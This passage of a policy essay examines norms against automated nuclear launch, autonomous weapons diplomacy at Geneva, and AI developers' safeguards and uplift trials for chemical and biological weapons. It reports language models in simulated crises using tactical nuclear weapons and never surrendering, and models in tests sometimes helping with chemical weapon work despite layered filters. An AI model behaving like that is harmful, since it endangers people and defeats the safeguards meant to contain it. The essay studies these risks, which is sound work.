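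The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament. Because so few people were available, each MP read both versions, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the non-automated one. But they did not find the automated threat more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not think it made accidents more likely.

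This result is awkward for the theory that automated threats work by being more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their 39 per cent estimate when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that giving way to an unprecedented machine would be easier to explain to voters. Both are plausible, and the study cannot distinguish between them. Reading the two versions together may also have prompted MPs to answer them differently, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this design is generally sound.

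The experiments probably overstate the effect of automation in one respect, because respondents learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving that it had given up control, because the other side would know it could keep a hidden override. If people thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the system was on, and adjusted their fears in proportion, the 12.3-point effect would shrink to about five points. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the effect, but argue that even an uncertain claim may frighten an opponent.

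Automated launch therefore has some value even to a state that is in no danger of losing its leaders, and an aggressor might want it too. States may have held back so far partly because few leaders have thought of using it this way.

However, a leader who wants to frighten an enemy with automation has to announce it. The announcement makes the breach far easier to see than a quiet change to command software would be, and gives other governments a chance to object during the crisis. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, and outsiders learned about it only after the Cold War, so it can't have done much to frighten them. Russia has since been more open. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, taunted President Trump online by mentioning how dangerous the Dead Hand could be.

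It is unclear whether disgust would weaken such a threat. Disgust might drive away the offender's allies, but people horrified by the idea of a machine starting a nuclear war may also be more willing to give in. In the first study, automation did not make people see Russia as a greater threat or want more military spending. If people found machine launch abhorrent in itself, they should have reacted more strongly, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that opinion of Russia was already so bad in both versions that it had little room to get worse.

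### Can AI advice make the promise meaningless?

Many people in government want AI to help with the work that leads up to a launch order, but few propose to automate the order itself. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in his command but must never make the decisions. Software could search satellite data for signs of a launch, look for weaknesses in a country's own command network, or prepare options for the president.

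RSIS describes several ways in which this could go wrong. There has been no nuclear war to learn from, so there is very little data to train such a system on, and software that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data to teach the system to ignore certain threats, and nobody might notice until it mattered. Officers under pressure may also rely too much on a machine's assessment because it looks more objective than a colleague's, which researchers call automation bias. This is the most direct threat to the promise of human control, because the next officer in Petrov's position might believe the computer.

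A better warning system can still be worth having if officers stay alert enough to catch its false alarms, as some rough numbers show. Suppose the old system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and the officer on duty recognises 95 per cent of them as false. One then reaches the leadership every 200 years on average. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms to one every hundred years, but officers trust it so much that they catch only half. One still reaches the leadership every 200 years, the same rate as before. If officers stop questioning the system altogether, one gets through every hundred years, which is worse than before. If they still catch 95 per cent, one gets through every 2,000 years.

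These numbers are invented, but nobody has good real ones. Measuring how often a new system raises a false alarm could take a century, but a government can use exercises to measure how often its officers overrule the machine, which is just as important.

AI can also give leaders more or less time to decide whether to launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. Software cannot lengthen the flight, but if it cuts analysis from five minutes to two, the president could have three more minutes to think. This benefit gives the Western objection to the UN resolution some merit. But commanders could also use the three minutes to fire sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Unlike those losses,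 the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

A subtler problem is that software could present a president with nuclear options that no person had suggested. Presidents already choose from plans their staff have drawn up, and the nuclear taboo has worked partly by keeping certain options off the list, as when Washington shut down the study of nuclear options for Khe Sanh. Staff may leave such options out for fear of harming their careers. That risk wouldn't restrain software, which would presumably include nuclear options if asked for every way to relieve a besieged base.

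Human control can still be meaningful when AI gives advice, but it becomes a formality if the person deciding has no other source of information, no time to use one, or no realistic way to refuse.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

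At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

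It would be a mistake to read the 95 per cent as a forecast, because the models played only against other models and the figure may reflect the game's design as much as the models themselves. A scenario that presents a ladder of escalation, with a winner at the end, encourages any player to escalate. The models faced no consequences for the millions of imaginary deaths, and may have treated the exercise as fiction. Newer models have since replaced all three, and developers can train a model to be more cautious. No government has said that it intends to let a chatbot command its missiles.

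The results are more relevant to advice. A staff officer who asks a language model what to do in a crisis gets an answer produced by similar reasoning, and may not see how that answer would change if the question mentioned a deadline, which real nuclear decisions nearly always have. Models also learn about the taboo from books, as a fact about how people behave, so they can describe it very well and still recommend a strike.

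### How could human control be made concrete?

RSIS notes that governments have yet to settle how to define human control, what counts as oversight, and how to hold anyone accountable when the systems are secret. The UN resolution mostly asks them to publish their policies. Detailed policies would help a little, because a government that has explained its procedures will find it harder to change them quietly, but a policy that only repeats the words "human control" would add nothing.

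A more useful policy would specify what the human must be able to do. Requiring a person to give a new order for each launch, after the warning, would rule out a fully automatic Dead Hand. It would still allow Perimeter as the Soviet Union built it, because that system left the order to an officer, unless the policy also specified who must give the order.

The policy could also require evidence that does not come from the same software. The United States already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, before it treats a warning as real. If one AI model combines both sets of data and produces a single conclusion, much of the benefit of using two kinds of sensor is lost, because an error in the model affects everything the president hears. Keeping the data from one kind of sensor out of the model would preserve an independent check but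 sacrifice some speed.

Exercises with planted false alarms would show whether officers question the machine. Commanders would have to be somewhat lenient with an officer who wrongly overruled it, or the others would learn to agree with it. Rivals could include these exercises in any exchange of test procedures.

Giving up launch on warning, the option of firing missiles before an enemy's arrive, may be the most effective change, though it has little to do with AI. Leaders have so little time to decide because some countries keep this option. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, argued for years that the United States should give it up. In 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first. That would not end launch on warning, since a country could keep the promise and still fire back before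 the first explosion, and the Pentagon believes China is itself preparing to do this. But a government willing to wait for proof of an attack would have less need for a fast machine, and its promise of human control would be easier to believe.

Outsiders could verify hardly any of this because command systems are so hard to inspect. But verification matters less here than with most weapons, because a country that makes its own launch decisions more carefully is safer even if its rivals do nothing.

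### Is there a taboo yet?

The best evidence for a taboo is that no nuclear-armed state claims a right to let a machine start a nuclear war. Those that refused to vote for the UN resolution gave other reasons. Governments behave this way when they think open opposition would look bad. Russia fits the pattern least well, because it has made no promise and Medvedev plainly was not ashamed of the Dead Hand.

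There is less evidence that automated launch is unthinkable. Shanahan immediately rejected the proposal for an American Dead Hand, which may reflect a taboo or just the view, shared by most specialists, that it was a terrible idea. Soviet engineers worked on automated launch for years, and Lowther and McGiffin argued for automation in a respected publication without becoming outcasts.

No government is known to have fully automated its launch decision, so other states have had nothing to punish. The closest test came in the 1990s, when Perimeter became public and other governments imposed no penalty on Russia for keeping it. They could reasonably say that a human still gave the order, but if people had felt real revulsion at the idea of automated launch, a system so close to it should have caused more of a scandal.

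At present the promise is closer to a shared policy than to a taboo, and it rests mainly on self-interest. Leaders don't want to start a nuclear war by accident, and they don't like giving up the most important decision they could make. These motives are strong in ordinary times but weakest when a leader expects to be killed in the first minutes of a war, or is losing a confrontation and needs the other side to believe a threat.

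## Can autonomous killing be stigmatised when armies already use autonomous weapons?

No government is known to have automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but navies have used weapons that can fire at incoming missiles without an order for each shot since about 1980, when the US Navy began fitting ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. Anyone who wants to stigmatise autonomous killing therefore has to condemn something armies already do, or single out a form of it that they don't yet practise openly.

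The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* points out that an autonomous weapon doesn't need AI and that a weapon that uses AI may not be autonomous. A Phalanx on its automatic setting arguably fits the definition that the CCW's expert group (GGE on LAWS) has provisionally agreed on in its *Rolling text* (2025), though it shoots at missiles, not people.

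### The case for a stigma

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued from dignity in a 2013 report that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not hold the power of life and death over people. On this view, being killed by a machine would wrong a person even if the machine never made a mistake, because nobody would have considered whether that person had to die.

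One objection to the dignity argument is that killing in ordinary war is hardly more dignified. A gunner who shells a map square knows nothing about the people in it. Defenders can answer that the gunner could still refuse to fire, as soldiers occasionally do. The possibility of refusal is a minimal form of respect for the victim, and it is missing when a machine does the killing.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be no such person, because its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, its commander may have been unable to predict what it would do, and punishing the machine would be absurd. The argument is much more persuasive for a weapon that roams a province for a month than for one that a commander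 sends down a short stretch of road, so it supports limits on how freely a weapon operates better than it supports a complete ban.

Under the Martens clause, proposed at The Hague in 1899, people not covered by a treaty are still protected by principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch also argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate both. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, but a taboo depends less on that dispute than on whether these weapons offend the public's conscience.

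### The case against

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can wait for more certainty before firing because nobody dies if the enemy shoots first. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He has also supported a moratorium until machines can meet the standard he describes.

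His comparison leaves out the operator of a remote-controlled drone, who is also out of danger and can wait. Much of his case for autonomous weapons is an argument for keeping soldiers away from the fighting.

Drone makers and soldiers in Ukraine argue more practically that drones need autonomy because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, often in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that software able to finish the flight alone raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Few armies would give up an improvement like that. But in most of these attacks a pilot has already chosen the target, so the figures are little evidence for the value of letting software choose. Armies also have a substitute for autonomous steering, as both sides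 in Ukraine now fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot affect the cable, though it limits the drones' range and can snag.

Defence against fast attacks is the hardest case for campaigners to answer, and most don't try. A ship's crew may have little more than a minute to respond after a sea-skimming missile appears over the horizon, and if several arrive together, nobody can approve each shot. The same reasoning increasingly applies to drones, because an army facing fifty of them at once will want a gun that picks its own targets.

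In 2018 the United States told the Geneva talks that automated functions could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate. As with precise nuclear weapons, this argument may answer an objection based on civilian deaths but not Heyns's objection.

### From London to Geneva

A coalition of campaign groups, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. It quickly got governments' attention. The CCW, which had produced the ban on blinding lasers, held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

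After that the talks slowed. Ten years after the campaign began, the group still had instructions only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in CCW 2025). In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records that delegates were still citing that deadline in 2025.

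Support for a treaty grew as the deadline approached. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript, though US and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt that day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly text (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

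The gap between 163 and 98 exists partly because a General Assembly resolution binds nobody, which makes it easier to support, and partly because the CCW has only 128 parties. Both numbers are well above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states, but the states that build most of these weapons have not followed. The United States, one of those states, voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 but against the one in 2025.

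### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member could stop the negotiations, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and some of what he reports is hallway talk.

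| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
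| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Majority states made concessions on Friday night to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning they had given up the promise of a binding treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

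News agencies confirm the main points. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a Friday draft, seen by Reuters, that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". This matches Løvold's description of that afternoon's text. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the verb in the final text, "elaborate", and the 2028 date.

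People who attended disagree about how much the conference achieved. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired it, announced a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called this a significant step forward, in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners called the result watered down. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

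The verb in the Geneva mandate matters less than the attention to it suggests. Russia sponsored the 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. That resolution specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate leaves open whether its instrument will be binding or prohibit anything, and either Russia or the United States can veto any answer. The mandate is a small advance on the 2023 instructions, which called only for elements.

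### What the main powers want

Russia has long maintained that the existing laws of war are enough to regulate autonomous weapons. In Geneva it fought over procedure and individual words, which let it block a treaty without having to defend the weapons.

The United States also opposes binding rules, and Israel has opposed them too. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that someone must approve each attack. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but every specific objection in his account of the last night is Russian. Other reports put most of the blame on Russia. The public record doesn't show whether the United States was content to let Russia do the objecting or was more flexible than campaigners think.

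China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. In 2022 it listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, which include having no human involvement at any point and being impossible to switch off once started. Hardly any army wants a weapon it can't switch off, so China could sign a ban on weapons with all of these features without giving up anything it is likely to build.

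The pro-treaty states want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. A dozen of them wanted this done within a year. Most of them do not make such weapons or expect to need them soon.

Even so, the opponents' arguments are mostly about law and procedure. None of these governments argues at the UN that machines should be free to choose whom to kill. This resembles the nuclear states' response to Mexico's resolution on human control, and it is some evidence of a norm, though a government can easily avoid saying something unpopular.

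### Do armies make their own norms?

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that many norms come from how weapons are developed and used. They say most scholars miss this because they look for norms in diplomatic forums such as those in Geneva. When engineers design a weapon, officers train with it and crews use it, they settle in practice how much a human should do, usually on grounds of efficiency and without public debate. When diplomats later ask what proper human control looks like, the existing arrangement is the natural starting point.

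The best evidence that military practice can make weak human control seem normal comes from air defence. Over several decades, navies and armies handed more of the work to computers, until the crew's job was largely to watch a screen and intervene if something looked wrong. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Armies kept their Patriots, and governments at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) rarely treat air defence as a problem. They have come to accept a level of human control that might have alarmed people if someone had proposed it in 1960.

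One difficulty for Bode and Huelss's argument is that a habit becomes a norm only when others disapprove of those who depart from it. Crews who let a computer fire may just be doing what works. The argument would have much better support if superiors began to reprimand officers for endangering the ship by insisting on approving each shot. Such reprimands seem quite likely on a ship under missile attack, but they are harder to imagine for an officer who wants to look at a person before killing them.

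### Ukraine and the Middle East

The war in Ukraine is a good test of Bode and Huelss's argument because both armies are changing their methods much faster than diplomats can meet. The evidence on these weapons varies a lot in quality.

Drones that use software to steer into a target chosen by a person are well documented and now unremarkable. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to attack bombers at several airbases. It said that pilots flew the drones remotely, and that those that lost their signal switched to AI, followed a planned route and set off their warheads on reaching the designated aircraft. People had picked the airbases and the type of aircraft. The attack drew enormous attention around the world, but very little outrage at the software.

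Evidence that machines have chosen their own targets is much weaker. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said the main feature of a Russian drone, the V2U, was its ability to search for and select targets alone. That is an enemy's description of what captured hardware could do, and does not establish what any V2U did in an attack. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no link to an operator, but people had picked the petrol station as the target. The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar would be the clearest case if it happened as its developer says. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in conflict zones in "some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out.

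The best-documented system in the Middle East is Israel's Lavender software, which is not an autonomous weapon because officers approved the strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts checked every target independently. The Straits Times reports that forces have since used "AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but that category is much broader than autonomous weapons.

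If the officers' account of Lavender is right, a norm against autonomous weapons might achieve little. People approved each strike and dropped each bomb, so an army could work this way without breaking a ban. Yet the objection that nobody really considered whether the victim had to die applies as strongly to these strikes as it would to a robot's.

Practice in Ukraine supports Bode and Huelss on autonomous steering, which armies adopted because it worked and which became acceptable before any government had defended it in Geneva. It supports them less on machines that choose people to attack. Kyiv has not confirmed a test that would have been an impressive technical feat to advertise if it succeeded, and the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 similarly played down its drone's independence once reporters asked. This is only a hint that the older expectation of human control survives, because secrecy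 about new weapons is normal in a war. Bode and Huelss could also reply that a practice can spread without public discussion. An army that openly described such attacks in its doctrine or recruiting videos, and saw no need to add that a human remained in charge, would be a clearer sign that the norm had gone.

### What the public thinks

Majorities in two surveys opposed autonomous weapons. When YouGov polled 1,000 Americans for the political scientist Charli Carpenter in 2013, 55 per cent were opposed and 26 per cent in favour. In late 2020 Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the campaign and found 62 per cent opposed, 21 per cent in favour and the rest unsure. About two thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half worried that nobody would be accountable. Heyns and Sparrow raised the same objections, though probably few respondents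 had read either of them.

But those polls gave people no reason to want the weapons. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments on Americans that did. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when it would protect American troops. A government at war would tell its public similar things.

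In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), another survey experiment on Americans, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka investigated which objections drive opposition to autonomous weapons. They varied what people read about accidents and responsibility, and also looked at concern for human dignity. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the machine made more mistakes than a weapon with a human operator. There was limited evidence that dignity mattered. So many of the people who tell Ipsos that a machine should not be allowed to kill may object partly because they expect it to kill the wrong person. A stigma based on that belief would weaken as the software improved.

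This weakens the argument from the Martens clause, because a public conscience that shifts when the enemy has the weapon is a poor basis for a law of war. Human Rights Watch includes the views of governments, scientists and religious leaders in that conscience, as well as polls. This makes it more stable but also lets the campaign choose whose views to count.

A taboo can survive weak public support. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found in 2017 that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. The nuclear taboo has outlasted such attitudes because officials and officers hold it too. Officers might come to hold a similar taboo against autonomous killing, but many of them are now being asked to buy autonomous weapons.

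### Would a narrower prohibition work better?

The most promising candidate is a norm against autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed it in 2021, together with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and limits on where, when and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. It was still pressing governments in late 2026, when its president told the UN Security Council, three days after the Geneva talks ended, that no weapon should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

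A rule against autonomous weapons that target people has several advantages. It leaves missile defence and radar-hunting drones alone, so navies would have no reason to oppose it. It is a different kind of rule from the alternatives. Campaigners could also link it to anti-personnel landmines, crude machines that kill whoever sets them off, which most countries have already given up. And it fits the argument from dignity, so more accurate weapons would not undermine the rule.

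The main disadvantage of a norm against autonomous attacks on people is that such attacks have military value. Small drones in Ukraine are often used to hunt individual soldiers, and an army short of pilots would gain a lot if the drones could do this alone. The rule would also have to say whether a drone may attack a vehicle, such as a truck, that can be expected to have people inside. If it may, infantry would be safer walking than driving, which is odd for a rule with a humanitarian purpose.

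An even narrower norm might forbid weapons that select people by face, sex or ethnic group. People would probably be disgusted immediately, without needing an argument about software, because such weapons resemble a death squad with a list. Armies fighting each other have little use for them, since uniforms and equipment identify soldiers well enough, so the norm would not protect soldiers in the trenches from autonomous weapons. It would still forbid something that some governments might want to do, because these weapons would be useful for assassinations and massacres.

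China's proposed ban, on weapons that nobody can stop once activated, would be the easiest to agree on. But these weapons have so little military value that compliance would not be evidence of stigma.

These norms differ in ambition, and campaigners may fear that the narrowest would make every weapon it leaves out look legitimate. The blinding laser protocol did reassure armies about their other lasers. But armies already use autonomous weapons, so they would break a norm against all of them from the start, and people would get used to the breaches, as they have with cyberattacks on infrastructure.

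### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about restricting these weapons will have to negotiate outside the CCW, and other campaigners said the same before the conference ended. There are precedents. When the CCW produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they had one by the end of 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area, and a treaty followed in 2008. After three countries blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

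A treaty banning a weapon can put pressure on suppliers even in countries that stay out. The United States never joined the cluster bomb treaty, but in 2016 Textron, the last American company making the weapons, announced that it would stop. Orders had fallen, and the company said the political climate made it hard to get sales approved. The effect did not last as well as campaigners hoped, since the United States sent cluster bombs from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023.

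The Textron weapon is also an awkward precedent because it was arguably autonomous. It released dozens of small charges that each searched for the heat of a vehicle and fired at it. The treaty made it illegal because it had too many charges. Weapons with fewer than ten submunitions are exempt if, among other conditions, each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". More than a hundred governments therefore agreed in 2008 that a machine finding its own target could be a humanitarian improvement over a bomb that hit whatever lay underneath. Some of them now want a treaty against machines that find their own targets. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the new rule is about targeting people rather than autonomy as such.

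Pressure on suppliers would also be weaker than it was for cluster bombs, which come from arms factories that banks can refuse to invest in. Autonomous drones are made mostly from civilian parts, and small teams write some of the software.

The states outside the treaty would include those that matter most, and probably also the countries near Russia that have just left the landmine ban. A treaty could still define the norm without giving any single government a veto, and establish what counts as a breach before breaches become routine. Negotiators would have to decide early whether they wanted the most signatures, the widest ban, or a rule that a frightened army might keep. The rule about people is the best candidate for the last of these, and it would be easier to establish now, while governments still avoid admitting to such attacks, than after two more years of fighting.

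## Could a norm stop AI from helping to build weapons of mass destruction?

Campaigners against using AI to help make biological and chemical weapons can build on the existing taboos against both. The treaties on these weapons forbid members to help other countries make them and require governments to outlaw them at home. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep theirs, but even those five may not help others get them.

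The people most likely to break this norm also differ from those who might automate a launch or a drone strike, because they include terrorist groups and individual scientists as well as governments. Shame does little to restrain someone who wants to horrify people, so the restraint has to come largely from the companies whose models that person would use. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that makes a similar distinction, arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Against a lone attacker, the norm works rather like the one that stops pharmacists selling poison to strangers, because it restrains the supplier whether or not the buyer agrees with it.

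### How developers draw the line

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the protections a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers one model released in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. The two companies' thresholds are very similar.

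| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "CB-1": significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats |
| Upper threshold | "CB-2": a substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | "Critical": helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without a person |
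| Verdict in September 2026 | Treated as past the lower threshold, judged below the upper | The same |

Both companies say they applied the lower threshold as a precaution, since neither is certain that its model has crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) took this precaution with all three models in that family, rating even the fastest and least expensive one High.

Once a model passes the lower threshold, the companies train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers before they are sent. OpenAI uses a quick filter to spot conversations about biology or chemistry, and a slower one to check whether an answer breaks its rules. Both companies also act against suspicious accounts and let vetted scientists do some work that the public version blocks. OpenAI still monitors these scientists and refuses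 them the most dangerous kinds of help.

Companies use several layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that two of its models had sometimes helped "in small ways" with chemical weapon development during tests in which they operated a computer, according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*.

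Nuclear weapons get less attention, mainly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. In 2025, Anthropic and the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile announced a filter for nuclear questions. They said that in early tests the filter distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy.

How well the safeguards seem to work depends on who writes the test. OpenAI reports that Astra, without any filter, responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the most severe biological requests in its own evaluation. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should. That was up from 66 per cent in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, though the same report says the best models refuse over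 90 per cent. The two tests use different questions, so both results can be right. But they suggest that OpenAI and SecureBio have different views on which requests are unsafe, and a norm is harder to enforce when experts who support it disagree about what breaks it.

### How much do models actually help?

The case for all these safeguards depends on *uplift*, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what other available tools provide. The best way to measure it is to give some people a model and others only the internet, and compare how well they do.

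Early trials found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. In a RAND Corporation study published in January 2024, small teams spent up to seven weeks planning fictional attacks, and experts saw no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those without one. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

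Later models have made those results out of date, at least for planning and knowledge. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact ratio is unreliable. A larger comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and that they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

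*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. This is the best evidence that the need for practical skill still protects us, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The people with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

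Companies' statements have changed too. OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 in August 2025 that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

In Anthropic's September tests of its next model, biologists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In a defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants who were asked said the task would have been impossible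 without the model.

The model also made serious mistakes, including scaling errors and guesses presented as facts. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes. This suggests that a trained scientist would gain more from the model than an amateur, which is reassuring about most potential lone attackers but not about the few with advanced scientific training.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments. Scientists also still disagree about the danger, and MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that quite a few think existing safeguards are enough. They could be right, particularly if materials and laboratory skill remain hard to get, but anyone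 who still bases that view on the 2024 trials is relying on evidence about much weaker models.

### Vaccines, snake venom and chemistry lessons

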